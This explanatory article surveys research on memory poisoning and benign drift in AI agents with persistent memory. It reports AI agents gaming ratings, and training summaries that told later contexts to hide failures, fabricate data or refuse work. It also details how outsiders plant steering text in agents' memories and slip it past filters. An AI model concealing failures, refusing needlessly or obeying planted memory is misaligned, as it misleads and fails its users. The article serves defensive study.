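# Telling adversarial conditioning apart from benign drift in AI agents with persistent memory

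## What is an agent with persistent memory, and what can change how it behaves?

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that acts on a person's behalf. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, reasons about it with some independence, and acts to reach goals its user has set. It sends emails, edits files or places orders by calling other programs, known as tools. Many agents also keep a persistent memory, which is text that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones, such as facts about the user, preferences, summaries of old conversations and solutions that worked before.

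An agent with persistent memory can behave differently in its tenth week than in its first. The user wants some of that change, some is unplanned, and some may come from an outsider who inserted a sentence into the memory. People who run such agents want a monitor (a program or person that watches the agent's behavior) to tell these cases apart quickly and without constant false alarms.

### How the memory works

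The agent's language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. In most deployed agents, the weights don't change until the provider releases a new version. On each call, the model takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing for the next call. It can use only its weights and the text it is given (the context), which is limited in length. Builders therefore add a store outside the model.

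The agent program OpenClaw has a simple memory system. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model's only memory is what the agent saves in plain text files on disk. One file holds the user's stable preferences, a long-term file holds durable facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day holds running notes. The first two load at the start of every session, while most older notes stay on disk until the agent searches for them. A background process that OpenClaw calls "dreaming" picks material out of the daily notes and merges it into the long-term file. Before condensing a conversation that has grown too long, the software runs a silent extra turn to remind the agent to save whatever matters.

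Other systems use databases or graphs in place of text files, but the steps are much the same: write, condense, retrieve, act. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the whole loop into two formulas:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call. The function *R* fetches the entries in the memory *M* that seem relevant to it. The model π, with weights θ, combines the input, the fetched entries and the current goals *g* into an action *a*. Then *U* updates the memory based on what happened, including the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward-like signal *r*. Besides adding entries, a well-designed *U* summarizes them, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries.

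*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates factual memory (the user's preferences, a company policy) from experience memory (what the agent tried and how it turned out) and procedural memory (reusable instructions for a task). Procedural entries matter most for safety because the agent loads them and follows them step by step. The paper also identifies four ways an entry gets written. Someone can explicitly tell the agent to remember something, or the agent can follow a standing instruction to save whatever looks relevant. It can also summarize a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. The instruction itself determines what the agent stores only in the first case. In the other three, the model decides what is worth keeping from a context that mixes the user's words with web pages, emails and tool output.

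### Why fixed weights do not mean fixed behavior

Du's formulas give a time index to the memory *M* but not to the model's parameters θ. The same model can respond to the same question with a different action if its memory is different. The agent's actions also determine what it writes to memory, which shapes its later actions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

A single missing memory entry can also change how an agent behaves, even though its weights stay the same. Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and summarizes its history as it goes. After a week, about 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of summary. The user said on the first day never to call the production database directly, but only said it once. Summaries tend to lose that kind of detail, and by the end of the week the agent calls the production database.

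Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran simulated agents through 50 to 200 sessions each and classified the ways their memory failed. Details disappear when the agent rewrites its notes. Similar entries accumulate and keep the agent from finding the right one. When a fact changes, the agent keeps using the old version or fails to recompute something that depended on it. Maintenance also causes failures, since replacing the model that manages the notes can lose facts that the earlier model had kept.

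### One example, several explanations

Suppose a purchasing assistant places 20 supply orders a day for a company. For months, about 20% of them, or four a day, have gone to one vendor. Over several weeks, that share rises to 30%, or six a day.

The user may have come to prefer the vendor and told the assistant so. That would be a *legitimate update*, a change that the user or operator wanted. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) includes test conversations in which a user's real preferences change abruptly, gradually, back and forth, or only in certain contexts. For example, a buyer may want this vendor only for urgent orders, but a crude memory may record that as a general preference.

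An agent's behavior can also change because its summaries turn one remark into a rule. Suppose a user once wrote that a delivery had come quickly. The next summary recorded that the user likes this vendor's speed, and the one after that contained an instruction to favor the vendor. This is *benign drift*, a change in goals or behavior that no outsider intended. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a liking for mildly spicy dishes becomes, after repeated rewriting, a love of very spicy ones, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

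Alternatively, the vendor may have planted a line in a product sheet that the assistant read, telling AI assistants to remember the company as the preferred supplier. A lasting shift that an outsider induces on purpose is *adversarial conditioning*. Its main means is *memory poisoning*, the planting of false or steering content in the agent's persistent memory. Microsoft (2026) found 31 real companies trying to plant recommendations of themselves in assistants' memories. O'Flaherty (2026) explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the planted text can take effect weeks later, in a conversation in which the attacker has no part.

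Two other explanations don't involve the memory. The company may have started buying other goods, which this vendor sells more cheaply, so that the assistant applies an unchanged rule to new tasks. Or the provider may have replaced the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had shopping agents choose among eight products in a mock online store. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release. With the same products on the page, the most frequently chosen office lamp changed brand, and one fitness watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points. The purchasing assistant's shift is 10 points, so a model upgrade could easily account for it. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their main experiments after about seven weeks without a version change, two of three models showed no statistically significant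 shift, but the third chose products in the top row more often than before. The date of an upgrade is therefore a good clue to whether the model caused a shift, and the absence of an upgrade is slightly weaker evidence that the model has stayed the same.

Drift is called benign when no attacker caused it, but it can still do harm. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored ordinary traits of a user, such as cost-consciousness or impatience, and gave agents tasks to which those traits did not apply. In all eight models, the stored traits changed the settings the agent used when calling its tools. Between 38% and 83% of the settings got worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. No attacker was involved, though the researchers refined their scenarios to bring out the failure, so everyday rates are probably lower. Conversely, an attack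 may cause no financial loss. If a vendor plants a note in the memory of a company's assistant but happens to be the cheapest, the company loses no money on its orders, even though the assistant's memory now contains an outsider's instructions.

### A word with too many meanings

Researchers use "drift" to mean different things. Lam and colleagues use "memory drift" for stored knowledge that gradually departs from the truth, and they treat poisoning as a separate danger. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use the same term for cases where an adversarial or misleading memory diverts the agent. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses "drift" for gradual decline without an attacker, such as when a financial agent's reports shift from the language of risk to the language of opportunity. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) places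 the start of drift at the step after which the agent's actions no longer fit any faithful way of doing the task, including cases where the agent is pursuing an attacker's goal. Hossain and colleagues use "preference drift" for the user's own change of mind, which they treat as a legitimate update.

A "drift detector" may thus be designed to detect attacks, degradation of the memory, or changes in the user's preferences, and its success rate means little unless we know which.

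### Has it changed, and who changed it?

A monitor has to detect that the purchasing assistant's behavior has changed, and then someone has to find out why, which is a separate problem.

Noticing a change requires a *baseline*, a record of normal behavior to compare new behavior with. Here the baseline is the months in which the vendor received about four orders a day, though the number varied. If each order has an independent 20% chance of going to the vendor, it will receive six or more on about one day in five by chance alone. A monitor that raised an alarm at six orders would produce a *false alarm*, an alarm when nothing has changed, on each of those days, and its owner would soon start ignoring its alarms.

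Suppose the owner raises the alarm threshold to nine orders in a day. False alarms then occur about once in 100 days, but the *detection delay*, the time or number of observations between the change and the alarm, gets longer. Even after the share has reached 30%, it takes on average about nine days, or some 180 orders, before the vendor gets nine orders in one day. If the change lasts only a week, there is about a 43% chance of a *miss*, a real change that no alarm catches. Better rules add up evidence over many days instead of judging each day alone, which improves the trade-off between delay and false alarms but doesn't eliminate it. All of these rules depend on a clean baseline, since the effects of a note planted before the record began would count as normal.

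Even a good alarm detects only that the share has moved from 20% to 30%. Tying the change to a cause is called *attribution*, and the figure alone isn't enough for that, because it would be 30% whether the user, the summary or the vendor produced the change. Reading the text doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent whose memory records that the user likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, a sentence appears in its context stating that the user now wants short summaries and no code. The evidence within that single turn is the same for several explanations: the user may have moved into management, may want brevity in daily meetings and depth in design reviews, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer, or the sentence may come from a document written by an attacker who hopes the agent will start pasting in code that nobody has reviewed.

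### Why the cause matters

Each cause calls for a different response, and some of the responses do harm when applied to the wrong case.

| Cause | In the purchasing example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate update | The user came to prefer the vendor | Accept the change and reset the baseline |
| Benign drift | A summary turned a remark into a rule | Correct the entry and the step that distorted it |
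| New model version | The provider replaced the model | Test again; adjust the instructions, retrain or go back |
| New tasks | The company buys different goods | Build a baseline for the new mix of orders |
| Adversarial conditioning | The vendor planted a note | Purge the entry, find out how it got in, search for others |

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes what the wrong choice could look like. Three agents prepare a company's financial reports, and one quarter the board's copy contains raw customer identifiers, which breaks the company's rules. The company assumes the model is faulty and retrains it. The violation stops, then returns with the next reporting cycle, and the company retrains again. The real cause is a document that someone uploaded three months earlier. It looks like a compliance policy, and all three agents keep retrieving it as guidance.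 In Du's formulas, the company keeps changing θ while the problem is in *M*.

Treating every surprise as an attack also does harm. An agent that refuses whatever contradicts its memory stops adapting to its user, and purging the whole memory to remove one bad note also deletes months of useful ones. Even when no attacker is involved, the right fix for a memory problem depends on its cause. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can give the same wrong answer because it never saved a fact, saved it but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it but misused it. A better search function helps only with the failure to retrieve.

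In March 2026, Lam and colleagues described it as an open challenge to distinguish drift from a legitimate update when new information contradicts old. It was still open in September, when Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and listed 13 unanswered research questions. One is how a monitor could tell legitimate goal adaptation from adversarial goal drift without substantially restricting what a useful agent may do. Another is how to separate legitimate learning from beliefs that an adversary has induced, and how to roll back the compromised memory without destroying what the agent has usefully learned.

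## How far do agents drift when nobody is attacking them?

To recognize an attack, an owner has to know how much the agent would have changed without one. In experiments, agents often change a great deal even when nobody attacks them. One agent had almost always refused certain harmful requests, but after three rounds of ordinary programming work it refused only about half of them. In another study, a claim a user made in one chat affected the agent's advice in later chats, including some on other subjects.

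Nearly all the evidence comes from staged runs with simulated users. These runs are good for identifying which kinds of change occur and what triggers them, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular company will see those changes.

*Agent Drift* puts the median onset of detectable drift at 73 interactions, a much-cited figure. That figure and the paper's drop in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, both come from 847 simulated workflows. The author based the simulation on assumptions about how agents built on GPT-4 and two Claude models behave, and observed no real agents. Both results depend on how theimulation was set up, so neither can serve as a baseline for a real agent.

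### Lost details and crowded memories

To measure the losses from each kind of memory failure, Zhu and colleagues planted facts, such as a person's budget or a team's decision on a project, in simulated conversations and asked about them at ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50. They compared ten memory systems and scored every answer against a key. The table gives the losses for five of the systems when OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both maintained the memory and answered the questions.

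| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS (stores and retrieves memory units) | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Consolidated notes | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

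The two systems that keep everything often failed to get the right entry to the model, and the agent often used an outdated one. With consolidated notes, which the model keeps merging and rewriting, the agent usually had the latest value of whatever had changed, but the notes had lost nearly everything that had stayed the same.

A better model helps only when the model manages its own notes. In that setup, GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts and GPT-6 Luna lost 9%. With a plain search over the raw history, accuracy fell by 37 points for both, because neither could use what the search didn't return.

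These failures are hard to see from outside. As similar entries accumulated, the agent increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else and rarely admitted that it didn't know. The test asked for bare values, which discourages an agent from admitting ignorance. Results got worse when the researchers replaced direct questions with tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Most failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. The purchasing assistant could confuse two vendors' terms in this way and send orders to the wrong vendor without any sign of doubt.

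When Zhu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with another model at session 30, the system that keeps consolidated notes lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than in a matching run without the replacement. Systems that search stored records lost almost nothing after such a swap. Even a stronger model can increase the loss if it discards more when it rewrites the notes.

### Copying past successes

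Memory can also change what an agent is willing to do. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that distills strategies from its earlier attempts. They gave it requests for harmful code before it had any memory, and again after it had worked through a standard set of software problems three times, with the resulting strategies in its context. The share of requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change, and the researchers had not deliberately put anything unsafe into the memory.

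They suspected that agents rely on past experience without checking whether it applies to the present case. To test this, they told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. The refusal rate rose to 66.9%, which supports the explanation, but most of the loss remained.

A second experiment looked at agents whose users rate them. The researchers wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback each received, drawn from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each history with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback, even though it now worked against the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Without memory, none of the seven models made an unsafe choice. The researchers chose histories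 likely to elicit this behavior, so the 60% figure measures how susceptible the models are, and everyday rates are presumably lower.

A check for false statements in the memory would miss this kind of drift because the entries are true. The agent did give the refund, and the customer did leave a high rating.

### Preferences and opinions that spread

An accurate memory can also do harm when the agent applies it in the wrong place. Dabas and colleagues tested this with stored traits, and the conference version of their study covers 105 scenarios in seven professional fields. Across seven models, the traits shifted tool settings away from their unbiased values by up to 3.6 points on a five-point scale, as scored by a judge. Those tests used invented tools, but they also scanned 6,062 real tools that agents can call, flagged 608 with settings open to this kind of influence, and confirmed the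 effect on some of them.

They also found that a stored trait pushed a model's internal activity in the same directions as an explicit instruction to behave that way. If a remark about the user's impatience affects the model like an order to hurry, a misapplied preference may be hard to distinguish from a planted command, even for a monitor with access to the model's internals.

Besides a user's own preferences, agents store claims the user makes about the world. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term "persistent sycophancy" for cases where an agent goes along with such a claim, saves it to memory, and relies on it in a later chat. In one of their test cases, a user insists that it's never right to throw belongings away, and the agent records this as a preference. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the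 agent advises the client to catalog and keep every item.

Mao and colleagues ran the benchmark's 1,600 tasks with sixteen models on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. Each task consists of a five-turn chat that contains the claim, then a fresh chat with three neutral questions. Only the agent's own notes carry over between the two. The agent's later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when it had saved the claim and in 35.6% when it had not. The second figure isn't zero because a model may side with the claim without having saved it.

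Most of the gap between the two seems to come from the saved claim itself. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the runs with a saved claim failed 28.4 points more often. Part of the gap could still reflect which claims get saved, since an agent may be more likely to save claims it would have accepted anyway.

Agents also altered the claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording a passing opinion as part of the user's philosophy. In 25% of runs, the agent left out that the claim came from the user, so the note read as a statement of fact.

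Newer models do much better. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with its successor, GPT-6 Sol. The latest generation of models still failed more often with a saved claim, in 40.8% of runs compared with 16.8% without one. The agent program also makes a large difference, but which program does better depends on the model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs on Hermes-Agent and 20.7% on OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed in 37.5% on Hermes-Agent and 76.2% on OpenClaw. An owner who changes either the model or the program therefore needs a new baseline, and can't use one from a company with a different setup.

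### Goals under pressure

Before most of these memory studies, researchers were already measuring *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profit, and the agent then received emails and news articles that favored an opposing goal, cutting emissions. No message told the agent outright to change its goal. The researchers deliberately made the pressure one-sided, but they didn't tamper with the agent, and a real fund manager would get some emails like these.

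They scored drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal in the undisturbed run, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in matching stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The maximum score is 1.

With a plainly stated goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its one and only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to an end, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240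 runs. Agents were also worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so a monitor that records only an agent's actions, and not its failures to act, would miss part of the drift.

Arike and colleagues tried to find the cause of the drift by changing the agent's context. Filling it with one repeated word, to the same length as a real history, produced little drift. Replacing the agent's own earlier replies with random strings produced much more. The agents seem to have continued patterns in their past behavior, and the length of the context mattered less. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

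A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash picked up the drift and generally drifted further. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Several of the others identified the right goal but did not fully pursue it.

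The result depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to order a queue of patients by a fixed rule, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of the inherited drift after a similar handover. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made recovery easier, though they ran only five simulations per experiment in this setting.

Both goal-drift studies took place within one long context and didn't use persistent memory. But a memory that stores past actions also brings them into the model's context, and a new model that inherits an old memory is in much the same position as one that takes over from GPT-4o mini. A habit that the previous model acquired may therefore persist after an upgrade.

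### Sudden jumps and plateaus

Drift can be sudden, so an abrupt change in behavior does not prove an attack. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The cause was visible in the logs. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. The timing means little because this was a single scenario with few test requests, but the result shows that one ordinary event can abruptly change an agent's behavior without an attacker. By contrast, when the same researchers let models retrain their own weights, safety declined gradually.

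Drift does not always keep growing. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, then took them through three rounds of related tasks, storing each answer for the next round. Because the researchers planted the misleading entries, the starting level doesn't measure benign drift, but the change from round to round is more informative. On average, models gave unsafe responses in 75.9% of cases in the first round, 75.2% in the second and 80.1% in the third. The misleading entries had most of their effect in the first round, and the agents' own stored answers added little.

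But when a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, the average reached 84.9% in the second round and 87.8% in the third. Three rounds are too few to show where either curve would end. Part of the increase may also come from the tasks, since unsafe responses on tasks that involved tools became more common in later rounds even for two models that Xie and colleagues ran without memory.

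In both studies, feedback seems to set off further drift. An agent that stores its answers but gets no ratings may settle at a level that a monitor can learn as normal. But an agent that learns from ratings can behave the same way for months and then change after a generous rating from one customer, which no baseline would have predicted. Its owner would do well to log the ratings alongside the behavior, so that anyone investigating an alarm can check what the agent was praised for just before the change.

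### Instructions that the model wrote for itself

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a kind of change that is hard to classify. When a long task outgrows the context, the model writes a summary, and a fresh context continues from there. Some models in training had added unrequested instructions to these summaries, according to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's account of the disclosure.

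In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries with text that resembled an attempt to override the model's rules. Some of this text had no effect. In one case, the model recognized the text as suspicious in the next context and carried on with its task. In another, the model was working on a literature review and added a rule to its summary that the final answer must be under 30 words and use no tools or citations. In the next context, it followed the rule and returned a 23-word refusal.

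OpenAI suspects that the model had trouble ending its summaries, and has fixed a related bug, but hasn't established the cause. When OpenAI had the model write the full summaries again, the strange text never came back. An investigator who reran the agent would probably have failed to reproduce the fault.

According to a separate report, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote summaries during training that encouraged the next context to hide a problem. One agent couldn't find the historical data for a financial model, so it proposed in its summary to make up reasonable values and not mention this unless the user asked. Later contexts often followed such instructions. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of the summaries in GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% in the training of the later GPT-6 Astra. These rates don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI's explanation is that training can reward a model for an answer that conceals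 a failure, and that a note to keep concealing it carries the strategy into the next context.

This is benign drift by definition, because no outsider was involved. Yet like an attacker's note, the text gives a later context instructions that neither the user nor the developer approved. A filter for planted instructions might well catch it. But an owner who found such a note in an agent's memory and looked for an intruder would not find one, and deleting the note would not stop the model from writing another.

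## How do outsiders shift an agent through its memory?

An outsider can change what an agent remembers without access to its memory by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared file. This works if the agent then saves the text on its own. In the attacks that Dash and colleagues studied, the attacker can't see or edit the memory and doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

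### How the text gets in

Attackers can exploit each of the four ways agents write to memory, and Dash and colleagues describe six classes of attack that do so.

Two classes of attack exploit agents that obey any instruction to remember something. In explicit command insertion, outside text contains such an instruction, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. In conditional command insertion, the instruction takes effect only after the user makes an ordinary reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion.

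Two other attacks exploit an agent's standing instructions to save whatever looks relevant, using text that contains no orders. The attacker can present a false statement as useful background knowledge (policy-conformant fact injection) or supply an invented record of a successful past task, which the agent later copies (false precedent insertion).

A model that condenses a long conversation tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can make a claim more likely to reach the summary by repeating it throughout the material the agent reads (salience-driven compaction poisoning). An attacker can also slip a step into a task, and an agent that turns finished tasks into reusable procedures may include that step (skill-procedure insertion). Every later run that ends without an error then counts as evidence that the procedure works, so the agent's own upkeep of its procedures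 can entrench the step.

To measure how often these attacks work, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases involving files, email, calendars and other everyday tools. They ran the tests on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, they checked whether the attacker's content had entered the memory, then made a related request in a new session. In the table, "saved and followed" is the share of attempts that the agent saved, multiplied by the share of those saved entries that changed its later response.

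| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and followed | Hermes: saved | Hermes: saved and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| False fact or policy | 8% | under 1% | 65% | 27% |
| False precedent | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Planted step in a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 36% |

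Hermes saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw, and it loads its memory into the model's context at the start of every session. In the OpenClaw setup that Dash and colleagues tested, the agent had to search for an entry before it could use it. The features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to steer. The exact rates may not carry over to other agents, because the tests used only one model. For some tools, the researchers also gave the agent the hostile text in a block labeled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent come across it normally.

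### Long delays between cause and effect

A planted entry can sit in memory for weeks without changing anything. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe it as dormant until the user asks for something that resembles the task the attacker had in mind. The agent then retrieves the entry and acts on it.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this "sleeper memory poisoning" and measured each stage of it. In 700 cases, they added a reusable piece of hostile text to documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and tried to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. When the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When it was meant to steer the agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. The researchers had refined the hostile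 text by trial and error, whereas a cruder attack from earlier work succeeded less than 5% of the time on both models.

The attack's effect then depended on the user's later requests. The system retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a false memory about actions had reached the model, it changed the agent's actions in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. The often-quoted 60% to 89% therefore excludes attempts that failed at an earlier stage. Counting all attempts, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

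Most of an agent's work can therefore look normal to a monitor while the planted entry is in place. Suppose the vendor's note in the purchasing example concerns only printer paper, which makes up one order in ten. Even if the assistant now buys all its paper from this vendor, the vendor's share of all orders rises only from 20% to 28%, and in a week without paper orders it doesn't rise at all.

Watching the session in which hostile text arrives isn't enough to detect an attack that works through memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, inserted hostile text into a single tool result and followed the agent through its later tasks. They then tuned the text to work through memory. With one memory system, A-MEM, the tuning raised the share of later tasks that the text affected from 21% to 44%, while the text's success rate in the session where the agent first read it fell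 from 25% to 19%.

### Text that looks ordinary and that the agent trusts

Some planted text is easy to recognize because it gives the agent an order. Filters designed to catch hostile instructions often miss false facts and false precedents, which contain no order. The best of four filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognizable patterns and 42.5% of those without. Retraining or adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped little.

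Ahad and colleagues tested 70 documents that read like company rules but were meant to make agents include a forbidden detail, such as a customer number, in their reports. Of the 70 documents, 65 succeeded. AprielGuard, a filter trained on memory poisoning, flagged none of them at any stage, partly because of their official tone. When the researchers reduced five of the documents to bare orders, AprielGuard caught one and WildGuard, a more general filter, caught four.

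Pan and colleagues describe attacks made of fragments that are harmless individually and do damage only when the agent retrieves them together. Because the fragments sit in separate memory entries, even a person who reads every entry could miss the attack.

Once the text is in memory, the agent generally treats it as something it already knows. In the study by Ahad and colleagues, 65 documents had an effect, and for 59 of them the agent cited the planted rule in its written reasoning as the authority for including the forbidden detail. To an investigator who read this reasoning, the agent would seem to be carefully following company policy.

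Agents place the same trust in records of past work. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) gave a data-analysis agent 110 records of past tasks, including ten planted ones that recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved records 48 times, and 23 of those retrievals (48%) were of planted records. The planted records were worded to resemble common requests, and the agent combined keyword search with search by meaning, so a record had to match on only one of the two searches.

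Srivastava and He counted only what the agent retrieved and did not report how often it took the shortcuts, so this result does not measure changed behavior. They also wrote the harmless records themselves and assumed an attacker who knew which files the agent would read. Still, the experiment shows that a small share of the memory can make up much of what the model sees, so counting suspicious entries would understate the risk.

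### Sudden attacks and slow ones

"Conditioning" sounds gradual, but many attacks take effect almost at once. Ahad and colleagues followed 14 of their most effective documents on four models over 20 sessions. They measured how much of the agents' safety remained:

$$S(T) = \frac{1 - A(T)}{1 - A(0)}$$

Here *A(T)* is the share of outputs at session *T* that contain the forbidden detail, so safety, *S*, starts at 1 and falls as violations become more common. *S* fell to 0.193 by session 5 and stayed close to that, at 0.185 in session 10 and 0.193 in session 20.

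A plot of these results looks like a step. A short, steep ramp would look the same, because the researchers took no measurements between the start and session 5, but other results from the study favor a step. About three quarters of the effective documents changed the output of at least two of the three agents as soon as the documents were in memory. The 20-session test used only documents with a strong initial effect, so a typical attack may do less damage.

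Other attacks fade over time. Yang and colleagues tracked five memory systems through sequences of up to 60 tasks, and in four of them the planted text affected fewer tasks as time went on. In the fifth, Letta, it kept affecting about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta includes a core part of its memory in the model's context in every session. When the agents started with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation in memory, the effect was weaker in all five systems and disappeared in Letta. In Memora, the text still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs, but only about 5% of tasks overall, so a monitor that tracked average behavior could easily miss it.

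In all five systems, agents also copied planted content into new memory entries as they recorded their work. Deleting the original leaves these copies in place, in entries that also contain the agent's own account of what it did.

An attacker can also make the change gradual on purpose. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called "objective drifting," in which a shopping agent told to buy cheaply meets a series of small hints in favor of a brand. Each hint looks harmless, but together they change what the agent buys. In *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026), an agent likes posts on a simulated social network for its user. The attacker uploads, all at once, a series of posts that lead away from the user's interests in small steps. Each like makes the platform more likely to show the next ones, so the platform's ranking spreads the effect over time. The agent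 in that experiment had no memory, but the platform's record of its likes played a similar role.

Benign drift can also be gradual or sudden. A preference can grow stronger with each summary, while the customer service agent abruptly started handing out refunds. Speed alone therefore doesn't show whether an outsider caused a change.

Ahad and colleagues write that their attack reduced safety 5.6 times beyond what benign accumulation does. They compared it with a control in which the same agents did the same tasks with a clean memory. After 20 sessions, safety with the planted document was on average 0.179 times what it was without it, and 1 divided by 0.179 is 5.6. This is good evidence that the document caused the decline, but it does not show that an owner could recognize an attack by its size or speed.

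But the paper isn't justified in also describing 5.6 as a multiple of the natural drift rate found in other published work, including *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *TAME* scored agents on qualities such as truthfulness, privacy and fairness as they built up memories by solving harmless problems in mathematics, science, programming and tool use. Their trustworthiness generally declined, though in some fields it fluctuated. The two studies use different tasks and scores, and a session in one doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of work in the other. Moreover, the agents in the control that produced the 5.6 became slightly safer, with *S* at about 1.14, so there was no benign decline to multiply. An owner therefore can't use the figure to set an alarm at some multiple of normal drift.

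### Attempts outside the laboratory

The attacks described so far come from experiments. The best evidence that outsiders are trying this on real users is an account Microsoft published in February 2026. Over 60 days, the company's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real companies in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one of the companies sold security products. Freely available tools had made the technique easy to adopt.

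The links were typically attached to a button for summarizing a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Dash and colleagues would call this an explicit command, the least subtle of the six classes.

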